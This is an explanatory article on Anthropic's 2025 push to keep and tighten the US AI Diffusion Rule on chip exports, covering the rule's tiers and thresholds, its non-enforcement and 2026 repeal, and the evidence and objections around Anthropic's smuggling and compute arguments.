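# Anthropic's 2025 proposal for government-to-government agreements on AI chip exports

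## The AI Diffusion Rule, from January 2025 to its repeal

In March and April 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, asked the US government to keep and tighten the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide limits on exports of advanced AI chips. Anthropic wanted the government to lower the limit on what buyers in most countries could purchase without a license, require government-to-government agreements for large chip deployments, and spend more on enforcement. The government never enforced the rule. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would drop the rule, and in November 2026 it repealed most of the text.

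An export license is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. Most goods leave the United States without one. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress gave the president power to control exports of sensitive technology, which the president exercises mainly through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS keeps a list of controlled items, decides which shipments need a license, and investigates violations. It also announces how it will judge applications. Under a "presumption of approval", applicants can expect to get a license unless something is wrong with the deal, while under a "presumption of denial" they can expect to be refused.

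The controls still apply after an item leaves the United States. If a dealer in Singapore resells American chips to a buyer in Vietnam, the sale is a "reexport". If the buyer is another firm in Singapore, it is an "in-country transfer". Both can require a US license. The foreign direct product rule also covers goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so BIS depends on this rule for much of its reach.

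### Why BIS went worldwide

BIS first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, to keep certain foreign military and intelligence services from using them. In 2023 it extended the controls to more countries and began to require a license for exports anywhere in the world to buyers headquartered in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5). Of these countries, China matters most for chips, and BIS treats Macau the same way. In 2024 BIS added a faster route for data centers, which could apply for advance approval as "validated end users" if they accepted security conditions.

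BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the Diffusion Rule, cites public reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries the earlier controls did not cover. To close this gap, the rule required a license for advanced chips going to any buyer in any country, with exceptions.

The exceptions rested on the argument that training the most advanced AI models takes very large clusters of chips, so a government that controls where those clusters are located can leave small purchases alone. BIS wanted the large clusters in places with a comparatively low risk of diversion, meaning the movement of legally exported chips to a buyer or country barred from having them. It did not want to ban exports entirely because, it said, foreign firms might find uses for AI that American firms would miss, and American developers might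 need large clusters abroad.

The rule covered model weights as well as chips. Weights are the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training and that are needed to run it. BIS controlled the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations, but exempted any model whose weights the developer had published. Anthropic's proposals on thresholds and agreements concerned the chip controls.

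### Three groups of countries

The rule divided countries into three groups, which commentators call tiers. Tier 1 comprised 18 close allies and partners, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, where buyers could import chips without limit. Tier 3 comprised the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, for which license applications faced a presumption of denial regardless of quantity. Tier 2 comprised all other countries, and most of the rule's provisions were designed for them.

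Buyers in Tier 2 countries had several ways to get chips. A January 2025 White House fact sheet gives the main quantities, and BIS's press release *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes how these options worked.

Small purchases were the easiest to make under the rule. An exception that BIS called Low Processing Performance let a buyer receive the equivalent of about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a license, and these chips did not count against any national limit. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders to qualify and mentioned universities, medical institutions and research organizations as typical buyers. The risk that smugglers would exploit the exception became one of Anthropic's main concerns.

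BIS did not actually write the limit as a number of chips, since chips differ in power and a count would soon go out of date. It used total processing performance (TPP), a score for each chip that regulators can add up across a whole order. To get the score, one takes the number of trillions of operations that the chip can perform in a second and multiplies it by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. Nvidia's H100, the chip that the 2025 debate used as its unit of count, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. (On 16-bit numbers it performs half as many operations, each on numbers twice as long, and the score comes out the same.) The license-free threshold was 26,900,000 TPP:

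26,900,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1,700 H100s

A newer chip with twice the score would have used up the allowance twice as fast, so a buyer who waited a year for better hardware would have got fewer chips but the same amount of compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models).

Above the threshold, a Tier 2 buyer without special approval had to apply for a license. Buyers in each country shared a cap equivalent to about 50,000 advanced chips. BIS would review applications under a presumption of approval until exports to the country reached the cap, and under a policy of denial after that. A government could double the cap, to about 100,000 chips, by signing what the White House called an "arrangement" with the United States to align its export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with American ones. Anthropic's proposal for agreements between governments built on this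 part of the rule.

Companies that wanted to build large data centers had a third way to obtain chips, which was to become a validated end user. The rule divided this status into two types. A firm headquartered in any country outside Tier 3 could apply to become a *national* validated end user, which would let it buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years for data centers in specified locations. These chips also did not count toward the country cap.

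A *universal* validated end user had to come from the United States or a close ally, and a single authorization let it build almost anywhere. In exchange, BIS required it to keep at least 75 percent of its chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and to place no more than 7 percent in any other single country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its chips in the United States. An American cloud company with a million controlled chips could therefore have placed up to 70,000 in Brazil and another 70,000 in Malaysia, but no more than 250,000 in total outside the United States and those allied countries, and it would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States.

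The 50,000-chip limit that press coverage usually led with therefore applied only to what buyers without special approval could get through ordinary licenses, not to a country's total. Small orders and purchases by both kinds of validated end user didn't count toward it. A Tier 2 country that attracted a large American cloud company and had one approved national firm could have ended up with several hundred thousand chips. The rule tightly restricted large purchases by companies that BIS had not vetted.

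### Eighteen months without enforcement

BIS published the rule on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The rule had taken legal effect on January 13, but exporters did not have to comply until May 15, or until January 2026 for a few provisions. BIS said the delay would give companies time to study the rule and comment on it, but in practice it also left the Trump administration to decide whether to enforce the rule.

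That administration decided just before the deadline. In a press release of May 12 and 13, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its enforcement staff to disregard it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, later examined the announcement in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), which quotes BIS's judgment that the rule represented "ill-conceived and counterproductive" policies and BIS's stated aim of keeping the United States at the forefront of AI innovation. Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions and trade risks, reported the complaint that the rule would have imposed "burdensome" requirements on companies around the world. BIS also objected that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

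These complaints were not new. The law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the May decision as coming amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The list of 18 Tier 1 countries helps explain some of the allies' irritation. It included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, leaving Poland and Portugal, both in NATO, in Tier 2 while Germany and Spain were in Tier 1.

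The government did not rescind the rule in May 2025, although many accounts give that date, including another law firm's alert, Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The date is at least eighteen months too early. An agency has to issue a new regulation to remove an existing one, and BIS had issued only a press release. GAO found that BIS wrote of "initiating" a rescission in the PDF version, dated May 12, but of "announcing" one in the web version of May 13. When GAO asked, Commerce replied that it had only begun the process and that the rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the process was complete.

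GAO reviewed the announcement under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, which then has 60 days to disapprove them by a special procedure. Commerce argued that the announcement was a first step, not a rule. GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not final and so could not yet be reviewed. But in May 2026 it concluded that the order not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The order applied to everyone and took effect immediately, and Commerce could identify no further procedure that might change it. GAO described the Diffusion Rule as legally in effect, though its rights and obligations no longer functioned in practice.

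The difference caused confusion about controls that both administrations wanted. Since 2023 a seller had needed a license to supply a Chinese-headquartered company with advanced chips anywhere in the world. The Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement from one section of the regulations to another. Once BIS had announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters could reasonably wonder whether the requirement still applied, and Holland & Knight (2026) report that they asked BIS. BIS confirmed in guidance of May 2026 that it did. Miller & Chevalier (2026) explain more generally that the informal rescission had left the older regulations in place.

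BIS had tried to clear up the text before that. On February 26, 2026, it sent a final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, but it withdrew the rule on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda had described the planned rule as rescinding "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and issuing a more streamlined framework for deploying American AI technology abroad.

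### The rule of November 2026

BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule in the last item of a regulation on another subject, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. Like the Diffusion Rule, it is an interim final rule, so it applies immediately while the public can still comment, in this case until January 19, 2027. The text uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "AI" because an executive order changed the government's terminology. According to BIS (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation.

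Its main subject is remote access, the use of chips in another country's data center over a network. Under the older controls, a Chinese company needed a license to buy advanced chips, in China or elsewhere, but it could rent time on chips that somebody else owned. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014.

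The new rule narrows the opening by requiring a license for advanced chips, whatever their destination, if the seller knows that a data center will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of compute, equivalent to about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. BIS counts data centers together when they are networked to run as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work among several sites. BIS will consider applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users, because it saw no comparable threat in them.

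The control also applies to chips already abroad. If a data center bought its chips for local customers and later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, the operator needs a license to make that change. A data center that was already serving them before November 19 has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, or it will "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers BIS's assertions about the legal status of these earlier deployments contestable, and advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up sites.

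The second part of the rule covers physical shipments. BIS now requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. The requirement does not apply to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, provided the exporter reports the transactions. As under the old universal validated end user status, an American cloud company can build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. The conditions are much lighter, though, with no equivalent of the old 7 and 50 percent limits.

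Foreign governments no longer have an allocation that they could double by signing an arrangement. BIS instead warned them that Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the new rule, and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. A third part of the rule tightens the checks that chip factories and packaging firms must make before they ship advanced chips for designers in certain countries.

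The Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement and controls on model weights are gone, but Morrison Foerster points to two provisions that remain. The Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception lets companies ship chips without a license for development, production and storage, except to arms-embargoed countries. The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips applies worldwide, so BIS can still control foreign-made chips sent to any destination.

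It is harder to establish what happened to the low-volume exception, which matters more for Anthropic's proposal because the company wanted to lower the exception's threshold. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter that welcomes the repeal, lists it among the deletions, along with the exception for Tier 1 allies and the data center validated end user scheme. Morrison Foerster's account is consistent with this, as the firm reports that BIS removed a number of license exceptions and names only the manufacturing one as kept. Deleting the low-volume exception would also make sense, because an exception for small orders has little purpose once most orders need no license.

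License requirements now depend on where the buyer is. A Polish university can import 1,700 or even 17,000 H100s without a license, as long as it has no Chinese parent and does not supply Chinese companies with compute above the new threshold. A buyer in the United Arab Emirates needs a license because the November rule restored the requirements that had applied to certain groups of countries before 2025. A Malaysian company could have bought its first 1,700 H100s without a license under the Diffusion Rule, but now needs one for a far smaller order unless another exception covers it.

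## Why Anthropic backed chip export controls, and who disagreed

Anthropic made its case to the Trump administration in two documents. On March 6, 2025, Anthropic (2025) wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting suggestions for a national AI Action Plan. That submission gave export controls a little over a page and also covered government testing of AI models, security at AI companies and electricity supply. Anthropic sent the second document, *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), to the Commerce Department on April 29, about two weeks before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule. The comment repeated the March requests on thresholds, agreements and enforcement almost word for word and added most of the reasoning behind them.

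In March 2025, Anthropic asked for export controls on the H20, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2024 for sale to China and that the existing limits did not cover. In April, the government began to require a license for it, which in practice stopped sales, so Anthropic did not repeat the request that month.

### The argument from compute

The April argument starts from scaling laws, the observation that AI models perform better with greater size, more training data and more compute. Anthropic pointed out that the training compute of notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, a 350-million-fold increase in 13 years. If capability depends this heavily on compute, a country can slow a rival's progress by limiting the rival's chip supply.

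According to Anthropic, China had skilled researchers and plenty of money but too few good chips. Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 910C, did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200, and only 20 percent of the chips made for an earlier Huawei model were free of defects. The software for Chinese chips also lagged behind Nvidia's. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, supports the basic claim. It found that Chinese developers used Western hardware to train more than 90 percent of 130 language models released between 2017 and 2024.

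Huawei's low output matters more than the comparison per watt, because China has plenty of electricity and can use inefficient chips if it can make enough of them. Anthropic's head of national security said in Senate testimony that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

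Anthropic expected "powerful AI" to arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It used the term for systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, operate a computer as a person does, and work alone on a task for days or weeks. It wrote that the first country to build such systems would gain "a decisive strategic advantage".

If that is right, controls matter most in the few years before powerful AI arrives. Anthropic also thought they would become more effective over time, because American chips would keep improving while China stayed at the level the rule allowed. It wrote that by 2027, countries with older chips could face training costs ten times as high as countries with current ones.

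### How the evidence has held up

Anthropic's main statistic came from Epoch AI. Anthropic wrote that since late 2021, American labs had increased their training compute fivefold a year and Chinese labs only threefold, which suggested that export controls were working. The underlying estimates are 4.8 and 2.9, from data up to January 2025. They compare China with the rest of the world, so the "American" figure also covers models from countries such as France. The estimates also depend on the choice of statistical model, and an alternative fit that Epoch AI reports gives 4.3 and 3.5. Because the gap compounds, the first pair of rates widens it by a factor of about 4.5 over three years, and the second by a factor of less than 2.

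The timing is a bigger problem for Anthropic's reading. Chinese growth slowed in October 2021 in Epoch AI's preferred fit, and in April 2021 in the alternative. BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022, so the controls cannot have started the slowdown, though they may have prolonged it.

Anthropic also quoted Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who had called the chip embargo his main constraint. Liang had also said that Chinese companies needed twice the computing power of American ones for the same results, or up to four times as much after allowing for gaps in data efficiency. *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a blog post summarizing Anthropic's comment, combined these statements into the claim that chip restrictions were "requiring them to use 2-4x more power". But a chip ban does not make a lab use its data less efficiently. Liang's remark is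 better evidence that a chip shortage hurts Chinese labs, which need more compute for the same result and can get less of it.

The figure of tenfold costs comes from a 2024 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It sits oddly with Anthropic's statement, in the same comment, that chip performance doubles every two years. At that rate a tenfold difference takes more than six years to open:

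2^(t/2) = 10, so t ≈ 6.6 years

A developer in 2027 would therefore pay ten times as much only if it were still using chips from about 2020, when Nvidia released the A100. China's leading developers use better ones. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips and that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on such chips in Southeast Asian data centers.

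There is little sign so far that American models have pulled away from Chinese ones, which is the most important test of export controls. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. For early 2026, it put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, four months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on December 3, 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best proprietary models.

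Other accounts differ in both directions. Stanford's annual AI Index measured the gap in performance rather than time and put it at 2.7 percent, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could be up to nine months, and lists export controls among the causes.

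These comparisons cover different sets of models, and all miss some. Chinese labs now keep some of their best models closed, so the true lag may be shorter than Raschka's 93 days. American labs also hold models back. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected partners. Even so, a lag of three to nine months is well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic, in its 2026 paper, hopes the United States can secure by 2028.

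Anthropic attributes the small gap to smuggling, the use of data centers abroad, and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. This explanation may well be correct, but it makes the original argument hard to test, because Anthropic can read a wide gap as proof that controls work and a narrow one as proof that they have loopholes. Chhabra asked senators to consider where the competition would stand without controls, which is the right comparison but not one that anybody can observe.

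The forecast of powerful AI by late 2026 or 2027 could still prove right, since a year of that period is left. In its 2026 paper, Anthropic wrote that it expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, read this as a postponement and joked in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, that the technology is always two years away. But the two forecasts are consistent, since a system built in 2027 will have arrived by 2028. Progress in 2026 was also fast. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as their monthly average for 2025.

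### Keeping data centers in the United States

Anthropic's second argument was that AI data centers could move abroad, as other industries had, because some foreign governments were offering American companies money and energy to build in their countries. American companies had pioneered solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, it wrote, yet by 2025 Chinese firms controlled over 90 percent of the solar industry and 80 percent of battery production capacity. The American share of semiconductor production had fallen from 40 percent in 1990 to 12 percent. Within three to five years, Anthropic argued, the United States might depend on foreign data centers to run its AI models, and perhaps to train them.

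Anthropic expected that under the Diffusion Rule's limits on chips abroad, foreign governments that wanted large amounts of compute would invest in American data centers and comply with American export controls, because they would have no other way to get it.

The comparison with solar panels is loose. Chinese manufacturers displaced American ones in that industry, whereas American companies would have owned many of the overseas data centers that worried Anthropic. A host government could still seize those data centers or cut off their power.

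The case for export caps is much stronger if AI development is limited by chips rather than electricity, because every chip kept in the United States can then go into an American data center. If power is the bottleneck, those chips may sit idle. In March Anthropic had pointed to electricity, predicting that by 2027 a single frontier model would need a training cluster drawing about five gigawatts and that American developers might have to move abroad for power. It asked for 50 additional gigawatts for AI by 2027. In April it also maintained that chips were the bottleneck.

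Anthropic's emphasis later shifted toward promoting American AI abroad. Chhabra praised the administration for spreading American AI technology around the world, provided it included American models and data centers as well as chips. The 2026 paper also calls for promoting exports of American AI.

### The warning about stockpiling

In its April comment, Anthropic also asked the government to keep the May 15 deadline while it considered changes. Anthropic wrote that Chinese firms were already stockpiling chips, and that any pause would give them more time to do so and weaken whatever rule came next.

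Anthropic's best evidence was Chinese demand for Nvidia's H20 chip. Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s to China in 2024, for $12 billion. In the few months before the government imposed the license requirement in April 2025, Chinese firms ordered another 1.3 million, for $16 billion. Anthropic also said that Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment had risen by about 46 percent in 2023, ahead of restrictions on that equipment.

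The figures show that Chinese companies buy early when they expect a ban, though orders do not always lead to deliveries. Demand for the H20 was also growing for other reasons. One of the press reports that Anthropic cited attributes a jump in orders to the popularity of DeepSeek's models. The figures are weaker evidence about the Diffusion Rule, because Chinese companies could buy the H20 directly and legally, while the rule mainly concerned chips that might reach them through other countries. Anthropic gave no figures for stockpiling by that route.

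The government ended up abandoning the rule, so buyers no longer had to hurry, as they would have with a restriction two weeks away. After May 2025, a rush of orders was less of a danger than a route that stayed open for another 18 months.

### Nvidia's reply and other objections

Nvidia responded on May 1, 2025, the day after Anthropic published its blog post. *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who mocked the claim that smugglers hid "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in fake pregnancy bellies or among live lobsters. Anthropic had taken both stories from press reports, but the pregnancy belly story involved Intel processors for ordinary PCs, so Nvidia's objection to that example was fair. But the anecdotes were a small part of the smuggling evidence, and Anthropic replied that shell companies and smuggling were well documented.

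Nvidia's economic objection was more serious. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that controls were already pushing American chipmakers out of China, and that the Diffusion Rule would force them out of the rest of the world too. Huawei would then supply the customers they left behind. This objection addresses the weakest point in the offshoring argument, since foreign governments will invest in American data centers to get compute only if nobody else can sell it to them.

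Huawei could not have replaced much in the short run. Chhabra testified that American companies' chips were about four times as capable as China's best and that American production was roughly 100 times larger. While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can also sell American buyers any chips it is barred from selling to Malaysian buyers. Huang's warning is more persuasive in the long run, because customers who build their systems around Huawei's chips and software may not come back.

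Some critics also argue that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. ChinAI lists this among the policy's drawbacks, along with the risk that supply chains will reorganize beyond the reach of future American controls. Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in semiconductors years before the controls began, and it cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The controls may still have increased Beijing's investment, but the production figures suggest that any added effort has yet to bring Huawei close to Nvidia's output. They also weaken the case for selling chips to China to hold Huawei back. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, American chips add to China's supply without taking many of Huawei's customers.

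Much of the disagreement about export controls is about timing, which determines how much these drawbacks matter. Ding has studied how earlier general-purpose technologies spread and found that armies took decades to absorb electricity. If AI follows that pattern, an independent Chinese chip industry in the 2030s would be a lot to accept in exchange for a few years' delay. If the decisive systems arrive by 2028 and governments can use them within weeks, as Anthropic believes, that industry would come too late to matter.

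Ding also doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer, and he warns that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation with China on safety. Anthropic disagrees, arguing that a close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly, and that China would have more reason to cooperate with a United States that was well ahead.

Finally, critics accused Anthropic of self-interest. Nvidia said it was trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic does compete with Chinese developers, who would be weaker with fewer chips. It might also gain at home, because limits on foreign sales would leave more chips for American labs, which Anthropic's comment said were being held back by a shortage. Anthropic answered that national security mattered more than any single company's interest. It later pointed to its September 2025 decision to stop serving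 companies that were majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever in the world they were based, which it said cost it profit in the near term.

Rivals with a similar interest took the other side, so self-interest alone does not explain Anthropic's position well. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic left the Information Technology Industry Council in September 2026. The trade association, whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, had asked Congress to drop three bills that Anthropic supported. The bills would let Congress review licenses for sensitive chips, require companies to track their AI chips, and press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The association said they would hurt American dominance in global markets. Nvidia had a clear commercial interest in defeating the Diffusion Rule.

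### From the H20 to the H200

After the government abandoned the rule, the debate shifted to direct chip sales to China. In July 2025 the administration reversed its ban on selling the H20 there, a setback for Anthropic. That month the administration also published the AI Action Plan, which endorsed denying advanced compute to adversaries. Anthropic welcomed most of the plan but objected that the H20 decision contradicted it.

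The objection was partly technical. Newer "reasoning" models improve their answers by doing more computing while they work on a task, and the speed of that work depends heavily on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. Anthropic wrote that Huawei's chips exceeded the H20 in raw computing power, but that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth. It argued that the H20 would therefore fill a gap that Chinese industry could not, and that selling it would not persuade Beijing to give up its drive for self-reliance.

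By the time Chhabra testified on December 2, 2025, the debate had moved to a stronger chip. The administration had ruled out exporting Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China, a decision he praised, but Nvidia wanted to sell the H200, from the previous generation. Chhabra urged senators to oppose this, calling access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He said American chips would relieve pressure on Beijing until its own industry was strong enough to compete worldwide.

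In January 2026, however, BIS began to consider license applications case by case for sales to China of chips below 21,000 TPP. The H200 qualifies, with a score about the same as the H100's 15,800. Nine months earlier, the United States had blocked sales of a chip weaker than the H100 for training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the plan "crazy" and compared it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

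In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its controls and leads by 12 to 24 months. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China exports its own older chips because American ones meet its needs at home. Anthropic asks the government to act against smuggling, distillation and the use of foreign data centers, and to close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. The only one of its 2025 proposals for the Diffusion Rule that it recommends again is more money for enforcement. Six months after the paper, Anthropic got part of what it wanted on foreign data centers when BIS issued its rule on remote access.

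## Selling chips without a license: the threshold and smuggling

Anthropic wanted the Commerce Department to "closely examine and reduce" the number of chips that a buyer in a Tier 2 country could receive without a license. The Diffusion Rule set this limit at the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year, which Anthropic valued at about $40 million. Anthropic accepted that the exception served legitimate buyers, but it saw a smuggling risk because the orders needed no government approval and did not count toward the country cap.

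Anthropic did not say how low the limit should go. It wrote that the right number depended on a full analysis of smuggling risks and commercial needs, and it recommended that the four members of the End-User Review Committee decide. The members are the Departments of Commerce (the chair), State, Defense and Energy. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the committee decides which companies become validated end users, and other agencies can join when appropriate. The committee also decides which foreign companies go on the Entity List, an export blacklist. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* adds the Treasury to the committee for some of those decisions.

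The committee judges individual companies, so setting a threshold for more than a hundred countries would have been a new kind of task for it. It needs a unanimous vote to approve a validated end user but only a majority to blacklist a company, and Anthropic did not say which rule should apply to the threshold. If the vote had to be unanimous, one department content with 1,700 could have blocked any reduction.

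### What buyers and sellers had to do

The exception was open to buyers outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, as long as neither the buyer nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in one of them. Sellers had to ship directly to the buyer and could not use the exception for sales through distributors. A buyer could not use it to pass chips on to another company in the same country. Existing bans on particular users and uses still applied.

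The limit applied to each "ultimate consignee", a trade term for the final recipient of a shipment. For this exception, BIS defined the term as the ultimate parent company that owned the chips, so subsidiaries of one group shared a single limit. The limit covered everything the group received under the exception in a calendar year, from all sellers combined.

Before a sale, the buyer had to sign a certificate agreeing not to pass the chips to a prohibited user and confirming that it had not already received its full allowance that year. The seller had to email a copy to BIS within 30 days of shipping. If a shipment reached 3,200,000 TPP, or about 200 H100s, the seller also had to notify BIS beforehand. A buyer that used up its allowance had to report that too. *New BIS License Type C75* (2025), a notice to exporters, gave the exception its own code in the system where exporters declare shipments,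 so officials could have looked up exports under it.

Anthropic wrote that these orders could "proceed without review". That is correct in that a seller did not have to wait for permission, but BIS would have had a good deal of information about the buyers.

The certificate had a flaw. BIS explained that the buyer would certify that the new order did not take it over the limit, but the wording it prescribed covered only chips the buyer had already received. A company with 1,600 H100s could therefore have signed truthfully before ordering another 1,600, even though the second sale would have broken the rule.

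### One buyer or thirty

In its blog post, Anthropic warned that people could make "multiple purchases just under this limit to avoid scrutiny". A single buyer couldn't get around the limit this way, because it applied to all the chips the buyer received in a year. If a company bought 1,600 H100s from one dealer in March and 1,600 from another in June, its total of 3,200 would break the limit. The most it could legally do was take 1,700 chips at the end of December and another 1,700 at the beginning of January.

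Splitting orders would have worked better against the requirement to notify BIS in advance, which applied to each shipment separately. A buyer could have received almost its whole allowance in nine shipments of fewer than 200 chips each, and BIS would have learned of them only when the certificates arrived.

The exception was much more vulnerable to groups of shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and can hide who is really buying. If their common owner stays hidden, each one appears to be a separate ultimate consignee with its own allowance. Thirty shell companies in one Tier 2 country could have obtained:

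30 × 1,700 = 51,000 H100s a year

That is slightly more than the country cap of about 50,000, and none of it would have counted toward the cap, because BIS counted only chips it had licensed. The cap was a total for 2025 to 2027, but the allowance renewed every January, so the same thirty companies could have bought 153,000 chips over those three years.

They would have broken the law if they then pooled the chips or sent them to China, since both required a license. The scheme would also have cost about $1.2 billion a year, and a seller might well wonder why an unknown company wanted $40 million of chips. But the government would have had to discover the scheme from paperwork or tips, because no official had to examine the buyers before the chips left.

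A lower threshold would have made the scheme harder in proportion:

| License-free threshold (H100s) | Approximate value | Chips 30 shells could buy in a year | Shells needed for 51,000 chips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,700 | $40 million | 51,000 | 30 |
| 1,000 | $24 million | 30,000 | 51 |
| 500 | $12 million | 15,000 | 102 |
| 100 | $2.4 million | 3,000 | 510 |

With a threshold of 500, smugglers would have needed 102 companies, each with a plausible owner and a reason to want the chips. Registering a company is cheap, so this would not have stopped a well-funded group, but it would have given investigators more chances to detect the smuggling. But a start-up that spends $12 million on chips also looks more ordinary than one that spends $40 million.

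Universities and small firms that wanted between 500 and 1,700 chips would have had to apply for a license. BIS would have presumed approval while room remained under the country cap. But applicants needed a purchase order or equivalent contract before they could apply, and their licenses would generally have lasted only a year. Few university orders probably reach $12 million, so the change would not have affected most academic buyers.

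The effect on the country cap could have been more serious. Suppose 30 legitimate buyers in one country each wanted 1,500 H100s. Their orders would not have counted toward the cap under the original threshold, but with a threshold of 500 they would have needed licenses for 45,000 chips, nine-tenths of the country's three-year cap. Anthropic did not discuss this. BIS could have avoided the problem by reviewing medium-sized orders without counting them toward the cap.

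### The smuggling cases in Anthropic's comment

Two of Anthropic's smuggling examples have little to do with advanced AI chips, and a threshold on H100s would not have affected either. Anthropic described "one major smuggling operation" in which a South Korean company sent 53,000 banned American chips to China for $12 million, or about $226 a chip, roughly a hundredth of the price of an H100. The operation ran from August 2020 to August 2023, so more than two of its three years came before BIS restricted AI chips. In the other example, the chips hidden in a fake pregnancy belly were ordinary Intel processors.

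The drivers who packed Nvidia graphics chips with live lobsters were from Hong Kong. Morrison Foerster notes that American export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the license-free exception would not have applied there.

The Singapore case is much more relevant. According to Anthropic, prosecutors there alleged that local firms had arranged to transfer $390 million worth of servers containing Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Singapore was a Tier 2 country under the Diffusion Rule, but nobody yet had to comply with the rule. With the rule in force, the exception would have let a single firm buy only about a tenth of that amount. The smugglers would have needed at least ten apparently unrelated buyers, or 34 with a threshold of 500. These numbers are a little too high, since part of a server's price pays for other components. The worldwide license requirement would have been the main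 obstacle, and a lower threshold would have made it somewhat harder to get around.

Anthropic also cited a press report that several smuggling operations regularly handled transactions of more than $100 million. Those transactions were also well above what one buyer could have received without a license. Anthropic's evidence therefore supports the Diffusion Rule as a whole better than it supports lowering the threshold.

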